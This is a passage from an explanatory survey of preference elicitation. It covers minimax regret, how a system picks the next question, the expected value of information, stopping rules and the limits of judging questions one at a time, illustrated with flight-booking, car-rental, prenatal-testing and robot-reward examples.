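| Whether an option's max regret is zero | No effect | No effect |
| Maximin | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Minimax regret | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Expected utility | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Lowest share of the best utility | Can change the choice | No effect |

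A system can therefore stop safely when max regret reaches zero, whatever the units. Stopping when regret falls below some small positive number requires a scale that gives that number a meaning. Weighing the benefit of an answer against the effort of giving it also requires a scale, because both must be measured in the same unit. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) proves that multiplying a person's utilities by a factor above 1 makes information more valuable, although the person's choices respond to it exactly as before.

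Some utility functions may be comparable when others are not. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), on agents unsure which ethical theory is right, suggests averaging the comparable theories into one and then using a different method to settle disagreements among the rest. In elicitation, a system could average over travellers who differ only in how they value an hour, but treat business and holiday trips separately.

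A rough exchange rate may also be enough. A system that minimizes maximum regret books flight C if one unit of u2 counts for between 1/3 and 4 units of u1. A system that maximizes expected utility, with a probability of 0.6 on u1, books C if the rate is between 0.6 and 3. If the system can't narrow the rate that far, it can ask whether the user prefers A to B, and the answer makes the rate irrelevant.

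## Which question improves the decision fastest?

In the last section, flight B cost $400 more than A and was 10 hours faster, while C cost $240 more than A and was 7 hours faster. Suppose the system knows only that the traveller values an hour at between $20 and $70. A is best if an hour is worth less than $34.29, B is best if it is worth more than $53.33, and C is best in between. Minimax regret selects C, which could leave the traveller up to $100 worse off than the best flight would.

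To learn as much as possible about the value of an hour, the system would ask about the midpoint of the range, "Would you pay $45 to save an hour?" It could instead try to improve the booking by asking, "Would you rather have C or A?" That answer shows only whether an hour is worth more than $34.29, so it divides the range unevenly.

| Question | Answer | Possible value of an hour | Booking | Max regret |
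|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $45 to save an hour? | Yes | $45 to $70 | B | $25 |
| | No | $20 to $45 | A | $75 |
| C or A? | C | $34.29 to $70 | C | $50 |
| | A | $20 to $34.29 | A | $0 |

The comparison does better in the worst case, $50 against $75. If every value of an hour is equally likely, it also does better on average, at about $36 against $50.

This question remains the better choice if the system goes on asking. After an answer of "C", the only remaining question is "C or B?", so two questions are always enough to settle the booking. Repeated halving takes at least two questions, and it takes six for a traveller who values an hour at $35. Those six answers determine the value of an hour to within a dollar, which is more precise than the booking requires.

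Both aims are still in use. *Geometric Preference Elicitation for Minimax Regret Optimization in Uncertainty Matroids* (2025) describes choosing questions by how much they shrink the region of possible weights or reduce minimax regret.

### Shrinking the set of possible utility functions

Market researchers developed the best-known methods for the first aim. In *conjoint analysis*, they show people several versions of a product, ask which each person would choose, and use the choices to work out each feature's value, called its *partworth*. With one unknown partworth, the feasible set is a range, like the one for the hour. With several, it is a *polyhedron*, a region with flat faces, and each answer cuts off part of it.

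Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), choose each question so that it cuts the polyhedron through its centre and across its longest axis. Cutting through the centre makes each answer about equally likely. If all points are equally likely, an even cut leaves half the region on average, while a 90 to 10 cut leaves 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Cutting across the longest axis narrows the region in the direction where the utilities are most uncertain.

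Finding the longest axis exactly takes too long when there are many features, so the method fits an ellipsoid around the centre and uses its longest axis instead. The two ends of that axis represent two possible customers with very different tastes. For each, the system designs the product this customer would like best among those whose total value, calculated with the partworths at the centre, stays within a fixed limit. A customer with the partworths at the centre would find the two products about equally good, so the cut passes close to the centre.

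The method can also compare four products at a time, using the two longest axes. Toubia and colleagues used this version in a web survey of 354 people about executive education programmes. In their simulations, the method did well in many settings, particularly when people differed a lot and their strong preferences made their answers more accurate. *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (2003) tested an earlier version for a different question format, which was best or tied for best in every simulated setting with few questions. Q-Eval (Iyengar, Lee and Campbell, 2001) applies similar geometry to choosing among items with several attributes.

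Shrinking the whole region of possible partworths makes sense for a company that has not yet designed its product, because any partworth might matter. A car-rental site already has its list of cars, so it only needs to learn enough to choose among them.

In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues tested a simpler method for such choices, called *halve largest gap*. The system keeps a lower and an upper bound on every entry in the tables of a GAI model. It finds the entry with the widest gap between its bounds and asks whether the true value is above the midpoint, so either answer halves that gap.

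The option with the highest upper bound has a max regret of at most m, where m is the sum, over all terms of the utility function, of the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds in each term. No rival can be worth more than that upper bound, and the option itself can be worth at most m less, because no option's upper and lower bounds are more than m apart.

If the model has n entries, n questions are enough to halve m. The system either halves every gap once, or skips a small gap to halve a larger one again. Max regret is therefore at most ε after

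n × log₂(m/ε)

questions. With 12 entries and widest gaps of $100, $60 and $40 in three terms, m is $200, and 36 questions guarantee a max regret of at most $25. In some problems no method can promise to be faster. One example is an additive model in which every entry has the same gap and every combination of attributes is available.

### Finding the rival that causes the most regret

To ask about the decision instead, the system must first determine which option it would recommend and what could make that option a mistake. It can compare every pair of options when there are three flights, but not when there are 62 billion configurations, as in the car-rental problem.

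Boutilier and colleagues use *constraint generation*, which builds up a short list of the rivals that matter. Each item on the list is a rival option together with a utility function that makes it look good. The system repeats two steps:

1. Find the option with the smallest max regret, counting only the items on the list.
2. Find that option's real max regret, against every rival and every utility function. If this is higher than the figure from step 1, add the rival and utility function responsible to the list. Otherwise stop.

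An hour is worth $20 to the traveller under u1 and $70 under u2. We can start with flight A under u1.

| Items on the list | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C | Choice in step 1 | Real max regret of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, u1) | $0 | $200 | $100 | A | $300, from B under u2 |
| (A, u1), (B, u2) | $300 | $200 | $100 | C | $100, from A under u1 |

In the first round, A seems to carry no risk because no rival on the list beats it. Adding B under u2 shows that choosing A could lose $300. In the second round, the two figures for C match, so the system stops.

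If the system has to stop early, the procedure still gives bounds on the minimax regret. The figure from step 1 is a lower bound, because a short list can only leave out possible losses. The figure from step 2 is an upper bound, because the system could always recommend that option. After one round, the minimax regret of the flights is between $0 and $300.

Step 2 has to find the worst rival without listing them all. When the system has separate bounds on every entry, the most that the user could lose by taking option x instead of y is

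R(x, y) = Σ [upper bound on y's entry − lower bound on x's entry]

with one entry per term of the GAI model, leaving out any term in which x and y have the same entry. An integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, then finds the available y that makes this sum largest. Comparison queries complicate the calculation, because an answer such as "I prefer C to A" ties many entries together, but Boutilier and colleagues show how to extend the programme to handle them.

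In the worst case, the list could grow to include every rival. With hand-chosen bounds on the utilities, the list needed only 63 of the 62 billion possible rivals in the car-rental problem, and the calculation took 15 seconds. A house-buying problem with 48 million configurations needed only seven rivals and took half a second. The system can keep the list after each answer, so it usually has to add only a few rivals before the next question.

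### Asking about the recommendation and its rival

The last round of constraint generation produces the recommended option and the alternative that determines its max regret. The *current solution* strategy asks the person which of the two they prefer. For the flights, the question is "C or A?"

If u1 and u2 are the only possibilities, either answer settles the choice. Someone who prefers A must have u1, for which A is the best flight. Someone who prefers C must have u2, and the system then books B, which is worth $50 more to that user than C. If values between $20 and $70 an hour are also possible, the system still has to ask a user who prefers C the second question, "C or B?"

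If the user prefers the recommended option, the rival can no longer cause any regret, and max regret usually falls. If the user prefers the rival, max regret may not change, but the answer still rules out many utility functions. As long as minimax regret is above zero, both answers are possible, so the system never asks a question whose answer it could already work out.

With bound queries, the system halves the widest range among the entries that make up the utilities of the recommended option and the rival. Suppose the recommended car's engine is worth between $30 and $50, and the rival's between $40 and $80. The engines then add $80 − $30 = $50 to the possible loss. The rival's range is wider, so the system asks whether its engine is worth more than $60. If the answer is no, the $50 falls to $30. If the answer is yes, it stays at $50, but the rival becomes a better candidate for the next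 recommendation.

Braziunas and Boutilier refined this in 2007 by estimating how much each entry contributes to the loss. Their score multiplies half the gap by the term's scaling constant and by the number of times the entry counts towards the difference between the two options. If both cars have the same engine, its value cancels and its score is zero, however wide the gap. They scored local comparison queries similarly, by estimating how much the loss would fall if the person gave the answer that fits the system's current worst case less well.

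Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) also choose comparison queries to improve the final recommendation. Their method is meant for high-stakes choices, such as selecting a policy for allocating housing to homeless people or kidneys for transplant.

### How many questions it takes

Boutilier and colleagues compared the strategies on 45 simulated users per problem, and these users answered bound queries without error. The house-buying problem had 20 attributes and 160 utility parameters. They report 150 parameters for the car-rental problem in this experiment, but 435 in their earlier test of computing times.

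In car rental, the current solution strategy cut average max regret from 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% in 80 questions, and to almost zero in 160. In house buying, it cut max regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. With 150 parameters, halving the largest gap would need at least 475 questions to guarantee a drop from 18% to 2%.

Two faster strategies did about as well. One stops the minimax regret calculation after five seconds and uses the best recommendation and rival found so far. The other, called *optimistic-pessimistic*, skips the calculation. It takes the option with the highest upper bound, which is a likely rival, and the option with the highest lower bound, which is a likely recommendation. It then asks a question that halves the widest gap between bounds among the two options' entries.

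| Strategy | Time per question, car rental | Time per question, house buying |
|---|---|---|
| Current solution | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Current solution with a time limit | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Optimistic-pessimistic | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

These times are for 2006 computers, and the last row leaves out the occasional check of whether max regret is low enough to stop. Even so, a rough idea of the right rival seems to be enough to choose a good question.

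Halving the largest gap did worse because it ignores which products exist, so it may ask about a combination of features that no available car has. A variant that first finds the available option with the widest total gap, then asks about that option's entries, did significantly better in car rental. It still fell well short of the current solution strategy, because an option's utility can be very uncertain without the option being a serious candidate.

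On small problems with ten attributes, the researchers could also calculate the effect of every possible midpoint question and ask the best one. The three fast strategies reduced regret at nearly the same rate as this exhaustive method, so the extra calculation gained little.

Eighty questions are too many for someone renting a car for the weekend. Boutilier and colleagues deliberately made the problem large and considered 160 questions reasonable only for high-stakes choices. On Braziunas and Boutilier's 378-parameter version of car rental, with 20 simulated users, most strategies cut max regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in under 40 questions, and each calculation took about a second. A strategy that relied on local comparisons did less well overall but worked very well for the first ten or so questions. That suggests starting with comparisons, which people find easier, and moving to bound queries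 later.

All these users answered correctly. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* that mistaken answers are a problem for regret-based methods, and *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* raises the same problem for polyhedral questions.

### Predicting what each answer would achieve

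The current solution strategy is a heuristic for choosing a question that is likely to reduce regret. A system can instead calculate the minimax regret that would remain after each of a question's two possible answers. It then has to combine the two results into one score, and how it combines them matters a great deal.

*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) compares three scores for bound queries. One uses the worse of the two answers, another gives both answers equal weight, and the third weights each answer by its probability.

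Suppose three options could each be worth anything from 0 to 1, so minimax regret is 1. The system could ask whether the first option is worth more than some number q. A yes would reduce minimax regret to 1 − q, because the system could recommend that option. A no would leave it at 1, because the other two options could still be worth anything from 0 to 1.

- Judged by the worse answer, no question is any use, because a no never helps. The system stops without asking anything.
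- With equal weights, the average improvement is q/2, which is highest when q is 1. The system asks whether the option is worth more than 1, learns nothing from the inevitable no, and asks again.
- If all values are equally likely, a yes has probability 1 − q, so the expected improvement is q(1 − q). This is highest when q is 1/2, so the system asks a sensible question.

Wang and Boutilier proved that the third score never gets stuck in this way. Whenever minimax regret is above zero, some question has a positive expected improvement, and at least one answer to the best question reduces regret.

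In the flight example, a system that judges each question by its worse answer asks whether an hour is worth more than $40. Either answer leaves a max regret of $40. The expected-improvement score sets the threshold at $34.29 instead. This is the same question as "C or A?", so the current solution strategy finds the best single question in this case without calculating the effect of any answer.

The experiments showed similar differences. In one, a bidding agent had to choose among low, medium and high bids for three goods in separate auctions, which gave 27 possible decisions. Wang and Boutilier ran 40 simulated users with utilities between 0 and 1:

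| Score | Questions asked | Average max regret |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answer | 5 at most, then stuck | 0.8 |
| Equal weights | 40, often stuck | 0.18 |
| Weighted by probability | 20 | Below 0.1 |
| Weighted by probability | 40 | About 0.04 |

Random questions beat equal weights in this small problem, but not in a larger one with four goods and 81 decisions.

With the probability-weighted score, the simulated users' actual loss fell below 0.1 within 5 questions and was close to zero within 20, when max regret was still almost 0.1. A system that waits for a strict guarantee can therefore keep asking questions long after it has found a good option.

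In a travel test, the system chose among 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco, considering delays, missed connections, the journey to the hotel and the chance of losing the room. When most users had similar utilities and the system's prior roughly reflected this, it found the best flight for every simulated user within four questions. With a prior that treated all utilities as equally likely, it still reduced regret very quickly.

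The system uses the prior only to choose which questions to ask. The system still makes the final choice by minimax regret, so a poor prior leads to extra questions but doesn't weaken the guarantee on regret. A system that also made its final choice by averaging over the prior would select questions by their expected value of information (EVOI).

### Rewards for a series of actions

A robot or a control program makes many decisions in a row, and what it should do depends on a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action in each situation. As with decision trees, the system has to choose among policies, and ten situations with four possible actions in each give more than a million policies.

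The value of a policy is a weighted sum:

V = Σ f(s, a) × r(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and f(s, a) is the expected number of times that action is taken in that situation under the policy, usually with later occasions given less weight. The sum has the same form as an additive utility, with the frequencies as the attributes. Max regret and constraint generation therefore apply here too, with policies as the options.

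Regan and Boutilier made this extension in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). They used bound queries about individual rewards and found that the system could reach near-optimal policies without knowing the whole reward function precisely.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a 10-metre route, 6 metres of which cross a carpet, or a 14-metre route that avoids it. Each metre carries a penalty of 1, plus an extra 0 to 2 on carpet, depending on how much the owner minds the wear. Driving onto the building's stairs carries a penalty of 50 to 1,000. Halving the largest gap means asking about the stairs first, since their penalty has a gap of 950 between its bounds. But neither route goes near the stairs, so the answer cannot affect the robot's choice. Although the carpet penalty has a gap of only 2, it counts six times in the comparison between the routes. Asking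 the owner which route is better settles the choice in one question.

Robotics researchers have moved in the same direction. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of robot movements, choosing each pair to rule out as much of the space of possible reward weights as they could. Wilde, Kulić and Smith argued in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) that different weights can lead to the same best behaviour, so some of the effort spent narrowing down the weights is wasted. They instead chose questions to reduce the largest possible error in the robot's behaviour. In simulations, their method learned faster and its questions were easier to answer.

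*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. For example, the system can treat two functions as the same if they rank all behaviours in the same order. In a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task with real data, this approach did better than trying to learn the reward function's parameters.

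How many questions a system can skip depends on where the robot will work. If the delivery robot moves to a building where the only way to avoid the stairs is a long detour by lift, how much the owner wants it to avoid the stairs starts to matter. If the move is specified in advance, the system can include both buildings when it calculates regret. Otherwise, it has to ask the owner another question.

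## When is another question worth its cost?

A system that has found its best question still has to decide whether to ask it. If the system books flight C now, the traveller could lose up to $100 by missing the best flight. But answering a question takes the traveller time and effort, so the system should ask only if it expects the improvement in the booking to outweigh them.

### What a question costs

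The most obvious cost of a question is the user's time and effort, which varies by question. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, point out that a question is hard when the user finds the two choices almost equally good. A question also takes less effort if it is about the same outcome as the previous one than if it returns to an outcome from several questions ago. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds the cost of interrupting someone, which depends on when the interruption comes.

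The user also has to wait while the system works out what to ask. In the 2006 car-rental test, the current solution strategy took 83 seconds to choose each question, which is probably longer than the user would take to answer it.

Opportunities can also disappear while the system waits for an answer. If there is a 10% chance that all three fares will rise by $60 before the traveller replies, waiting costs $6 on average.

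Finally, answers can reveal private information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Value of Information* that questions may draw out sensitive details, such as medical symptoms, and recommend collecting as little information as possible. Sometimes the system can avoid the problem by asking a different question. If u2 describes a traveller on the way to a job interview, the system can ask "A or B?" without learning about the interview.

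### What an answer is worth

The *expected value of information* (EVOI) of a question is the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the expected value of the best decision now:

EVOI = Σ Pr(answer) × [value of the best option given that answer] − value of the best option now

EVOI leaves out the cost of asking. The system should ask if the EVOI is higher than that cost.

Suppose u1 has a probability of 0.6. Flights A and B then each have an expected value of $380, and flight C has an expected value of $420, so the system would book C. It could first ask, "Do you have time to spare on this trip?" A traveller with u1 says yes with probability 0.8, and one with u2 with probability 0.1.

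| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability of u1 afterwards | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.52 | 0.92 | $396 | $235 | $323 | A |
| No | 0.48 | 0.25 | $362.50 | $537.50 | $525 | B |

The average value after the answer is 0.52 × $396 + 0.48 × $537.50, or about $464. The best booking now is worth $420, so the question is worth $44.

After a yes, switching from C to A gains $73, even though A, the best flight, is then worth only $396. Without the answer, the system would have booked this traveller on C, which is worth $323 to them on average. After a no, switching from C to B gains $12.50.

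EVOI is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer. It is zero when every answer leads to the same booking, even if the system learns something. Suppose travellers say yes to another question with probability 0.6 under u1 and 0.4 under u2. A yes raises the probability of u1 to 0.69, and a no lowers it to 0.5. Flight C is the best booking at both probabilities, so the question on its own has an EVOI of zero.

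When several questions are available, the system should pick the one with the largest EVOI after subtracting its cost. A reliable answer to "A or B?" would reveal which utility function the traveller has, raising the average value to 0.6 × $400 + 0.4 × $650 = $500, so the question is worth $80. But if comparing the two flights properly took $50 worth of effort, the net gain would be $30. The $44 question would then be the better choice if answering it cost $5, because its net gain would be $39.

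### Stopping without a prior

A system with only a feasible utility set cannot calculate EVOI, but it can work out when to stop. Suppose option A is worth between $800 and $1,000 to the user, and option B between $980 and $1,200. Choosing B can lose at most $1,000 − $980 = $20. The system should stop if another question would cost more than $20, even though the range for each option is still at least $200 wide.

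This works because perfect information about the user is never worth more than the minimax regret, whatever the prior. With perfect information, the system would always choose the best option for the user's real utility function. The value of that information is

Σ p(u) × [max over y of u(y)] − max over x of Σ p(u) × u(x)

Let x* be the option that minimax regret selects. Its average utility cannot be higher than that of the best x in the second term. Putting x* there can therefore only make the whole expression larger, so the value of perfect information is at most

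Σ p(u) × [max over y of u(y) − u(x*)]

This is the expected loss from choosing x*. As shown earlier, an option's expected loss is never more than its max regret, which for x* is the minimax regret.

For the flights, perfect information is worth $500 − $420 = $80, and the minimax regret is $100. A different prior could raise the value of perfect information to at most about $86, when u1 has a probability of 5/7. This $86 is also the lowest expected regret the system could guarantee by choosing between A and C at random.

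No answer or series of answers can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth at most the minimax regret. If every question costs more than that, the system should stop, even if it could plan several questions ahead. Wang and Boutilier also suggest weighing bounds on regret against the cost of a query. The minimax regret is a valid limit only if the feasible set contains the user's real utility function, so it can fail if the model omits an interaction between attributes.

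A question may not be worth asking even if the minimax regret exceeds its cost. In the example with options A and B, suppose every value in each range is equally likely and the two values are independent. Choosing B would be a mistake only if both values were between $980 and $1,000 and A's was higher. Perfect information would then be worth about 3 cents, or five seconds of the user's time if they value it at $20 an hour. A system that kept asking until it had a guarantee would waste nearly all of the user's effort.

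### An experiment with prenatal tests

Boutilier wrote in 2002 that little research had explored the trade-off between elicitation effort and decision quality, with the main exception being the work of Chajewska, Koller and Parr. They studied women deciding whether to have a prenatal test, which test to have, and whether to end the pregnancy after the result. The more accurate test can be done earlier but carries a higher risk of miscarriage. Doctors had been recommending testing to all women over 35, whatever their preferences.

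Their system starts with a prior over utilities from earlier patients and finds the best plan for the average utilities under that prior. It then calculates this plan's expected loss, which equals the value of perfect information. If the loss is above a chosen limit, it asks the bound query with the highest EVOI, updates its beliefs and repeats.

A bound query can use any probability as its threshold, so there are infinitely many possible queries to compare. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best threshold is always a value at which two plans are equally good.

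The same reasoning applies to the traveller who values an hour at between $20 and $70, with every value equally likely. Only three thresholds need checking: $34.29, where A and C tie; $40, where A and B tie; and $53.33, where B and C tie. Asking whether an hour is worth more than $40 has an EVOI of $15, compared with $14.29 for the $34.29 threshold and $8.33 for the $53.33 threshold. The minimax-regret system in the last section chose $34.29 because it selects questions to reduce the largest possible loss.

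Chajewska and colleagues tested the system on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women. They split the women into five groups and tested on each group in turn, using a prior built from the other four. They ran the tests separately for each age of the mother, because the risk of Down's syndrome rises with age. The table gives the range of averages across ages, with losses measured on a utility scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

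| | Looser limit on expected loss | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions for any woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average actual loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest actual loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Asking a handful of questions takes far less time than an interview lasting several hours. The questions were also fairly easy, because the probability in the gamble, averaged over 20 questions, was 0.21 away from the point where the woman would have found the two choices equally good.

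The system usually predicted a higher loss than the women actually had, so it tended to ask too many questions. But at the looser limit, one woman's loss was more than a quarter of the scale. Expected loss is an average over possible users, so a low value gives little protection to someone with unusual preferences.

The answers to the system's questions came from the women's recorded utility functions, not from the women themselves, so nobody became tired or changed her mind. The sample was also too small to learn how the utilities of different outcomes depend on one another, and the reported results treat them as independent.

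Limiting expected loss is also different from comparing EVOI with cost. The expected loss for the flights is $80, so with a limit of $50 the system would keep asking even if the only question left was the one that never changes the booking. It would need a separate check that some question was worth asking.

### Recommending and asking at the same time

Many websites show several products and let the user choose. The choice also answers a comparison query, so one list can serve as both a recommendation and a question. These aims might seem to conflict, because the options a user will probably like may not be the ones that best separate users with different tastes.

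*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proved that if a system has a prior, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about. The table shows this for pairs of flights, again with probability 0.6 on u1.

| Pair | Average value if the user takes the better one | Average value if the system books after the answer |
|---|---|---|
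| A and B | $500 | $500 |
| A and C | $480 | $500 |
| B and C | $440 | $500 |

The best pair to recommend is A and B, although C is the best single flight. Asking the user to choose between A and B is also at least as good as asking about any other pair. Asking about a set of flights is always worth at least as much as recommending the same set, because the system can then book the flight the user picks or a better one. For example, a user who prefers C to A must have u2, so the system books B.

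The proof replaces each option in a question with the flight the system would book if the user picked that option. After asking "A or C?", the system would book A or B, so the new pair is A and B. A user who chooses directly from the new pair does at least as well as with the system's booking, because the pair includes that booking. The best set of recommendations is therefore worth at least as much as the best question. Asking about a set is also worth at least as much as recommending it, so the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about.

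Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) give a matching result for minimax regret in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*. If a set of options minimises the largest possible loss when the user chooses from it, then asking the user to choose from that set also gives the lowest max regret after the worst answer. They find that the results still hold when users make some mistakes.

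This makes good questions easier to find, because the system can look for a good set of recommendations instead of calculating the effect of every answer. A simple method adds one option at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the set. For the flights, it picks C and then A, a set worth $480, while the best set is worth $500. Viappiani and Boutilier show that with a prior, this method is guaranteed to come reasonably close to the best set. They also turn the replacement step from the proof into a search method called *query iteration*, which changes A and C to A and B in one round.

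It also makes questions cheaper. If users are going to look through a list of flights anyway, the answer costs them only a click.

### Asking about a million products

Even with these shortcuts, a large catalogue has too many pairs to check quickly. A million books form about 500 billion pairs. In tests reported in *Gradient-Based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020), checking every pair of only 1,682 films took more than a day.

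The method represents each product as a list of numbers and temporarily allows invented products with any numbers. It starts with a few invented products and adjusts their numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most increases EVOI. It then uses the replacement step to turn the invented products into real ones. With a million books to choose from, the fastest version took about one second to find a question, whether the question compared two books or five. Building the question one book at a time took 4 seconds for two books and 18 for five.

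On the film data, the best methods needed five or six questions about pairs of films to cut the average loss from just under 0.3 to 0.03. With five films per question, they needed only three or four. But five films take longer to compare than two, so fewer questions may not mean less effort.

People may also have trouble comparing films they have not seen. Vendrov and colleagues therefore extended the method to questions about a few attributes, such as "comedy or drama?" Because such a question is easier to answer, it may be the better choice even if it has a lower EVOI than one about specific films.

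Vendrov and colleagues note that a system can use EVOI to decide when to stop asking questions, but they asked every simulated user in their film experiment ten questions, so they didn't test a stopping rule. The experiment does show how quickly good questions improve a recommendation.

### Rules for stopping

Many systems stop asking questions without comparing costs and benefits. *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (2024) describes two common rules: stop after a fixed number of questions, or when the model of the user's preferences reaches a target accuracy. A fixed number may be too many for one user and too few for another. A target accuracy may require questions that don't affect the choice.

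*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) applies the EVOI rule to an agent that negotiates for its user. The agent keeps asking the question with the highest EVOI minus cost until no question is worth its cost.

In their example, the agent can offer a neighbour some battery capacity now or some energy in 15 minutes. Suppose the immediate deal has a utility of 0.7 for the user and the later deal has a utility somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Asking whether the later deal has a utility above 0.75 has an EVOI of 0.0375 if the neighbour is sure to accept either deal. If the neighbour accepts each with probability 0.5, the EVOI falls to about 0.009, because knowing which deal the user prefers is less useful when the neighbour may refuse it.

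Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule in three simulated negotiations with 258 possible questions. At every cost they tried, the rule did better than asking a fixed number of questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the user. When each question cost less than 6% of the maximum utility, it also did significantly better than asking nothing. At high enough costs it stopped asking altogether. The simulated users always answered truthfully.

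In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026), the user sets an acceptable loss instead of a cost. The user compares two options at a time and judges how many times better one is than the other. For each rival of the leading option, the system calculates the probability that the rival is better by more than the acceptable loss, such as 5%. It stops when these probabilities add up to 10% or less, or after a maximum number of questions.

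Comparing every pair of 15 options takes 105 judgments. In simulations, this method needed 35 to 42 on average, with a maximum of 45. Between 28% and 70% of the runs with 11 or 15 options stopped before the maximum, and the user lost more than 5% in at most 9.5% of those runs. But that share rose above 17% when judgments were less consistent than assumed. The rule also treats a user who enjoys the questions the same as one who hates them, if both accept a 5% loss.

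Dong and colleagues use the EVOI rule with language models, which estimate the probability of each possible answer. They tested it on a guessing game with animals and diseases, where naming the right disease earned ten times as much as naming the right animal. The table compares the EVOI rule's results using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model since superseded, with those of the best of several simpler rules that the researchers tuned for each cost.

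| Cost per question | Reward with the EVOI rule | Reward with the best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

With accurate estimates, the EVOI rule would do no worse on average than asking nothing, because it selects a question only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The result at the highest cost suggests that the model's estimates of the answers' value were too high.

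Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in the calculation. Suppose the system books flight A and the traveller can switch to B afterwards with $10 worth of effort. The average value is 0.6 × $400 + 0.4 × ($650 − $10) = $496. If answering "A or B?" also takes $10 worth of effort, asking first gives $500 − $10 = $490. Booking first is better because only travellers with u2 have to do anything. If changing the ticket also incurred a $100 charge, booking first would be worth only $456, and the system should ask. The calculation assumes that travellers check the booking and notice the mistake.

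In a test on household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

### Putting a price on effort

All these comparisons require measuring the effort of answering and the benefit to the decision in the same unit. For some choices, the utility function already provides that unit. An hour is worth $20 to the traveller under u1 and $70 under u2, so with a probability of 0.6 on u1, an hour spent answering questions is worth $40 on average. The question valued at $44 would be worth asking even if it took an hour. But an hour of answering questions may be more tiring than an hour on a plane, and the dollar value of time doesn't include any harm from disclosing private information.

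The cost of a question is harder to judge when utility is measured from 0 to 1. In the negotiation tests, questions were clearly worth asking at costs up to 6% of the maximum utility. That is $3 if the best possible deal is worth $50 more than no deal, and $3,000 if it is worth $50,000 more, even though the same question takes the same effort in both cases.

For the prenatal tests, an expected loss of 0.01 is as bad as a 1% chance of getting the worst outcome instead of the best. Few women would accept that risk to avoid another ten minutes of questions, so saving time is hardly enough reason to stop after three or four. A better reason is that people make more mistakes as they tire, so their answers become less useful and take more effort.

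Few researchers say how to set the cost of a question. Chajewska and colleagues wrote that it would be easy to include the effort of each question in the calculation, but did not do so in their experiment. Baarslag and Kaisers tried a range of costs and left measuring "user bother" to future work. Dong and colleagues gave every question the same cost and called accurately modelling mental effort "a major, open research challenge". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user configure the costs, so the user has to know them. Experiments can measure how long people take to answer, but someone still has to decide how many minutes of answering questions a better booking is worth.

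A system can also let the user decide when to stop. Viappiani and Boutilier describe questioning that can end when the user accepts a proposed option. Users know how tired they are of answering, but not how much they could still gain. A system that uses minimax regret can give them an upper bound: "More questions could save you at most $20. Do you want to continue?"

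## When does judging questions one at a time go wrong?

The last section included a question with an EVOI of zero, because the system books flight C after either answer. Travellers say yes to it with probability 0.6 under u1 and 0.4 under u2. Suppose there is a second question with the same answer probabilities, and a traveller's two answers are independent given their utility function. Two yeses raise the probability of u1 from 0.6 to 0.77. Flight A is then the best booking, worth $20 more than C. The probability of two yeses is 0.28, so the pair of questions is worth 0.28 × $20 = $5.60, although each is worth nothing alone.

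A *myopic* strategy values each question as if it were the last one before the decision. It would ask neither question here, even at ten cents each. The same thing happens whenever several answers together could change the choice but no single answer could.

### One safe option and six gambles

Boutilier gave a starker example in 2002. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user likes exactly two neighbouring ones, such as 1 and 2 or 6 and 1. All six pairs are equally likely. An outcome the user likes is worth 0.95 on average, and one they don't like 0.05. The system can choose a safe option worth 0.75 or one of six gambles, each giving an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes.

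The system can ask whether the user likes a particular outcome:

| What the system has learned | Pairs left | Best gamble | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| The user doesn't like outcome 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The user likes outcome 2 | 2 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| The user likes outcomes 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

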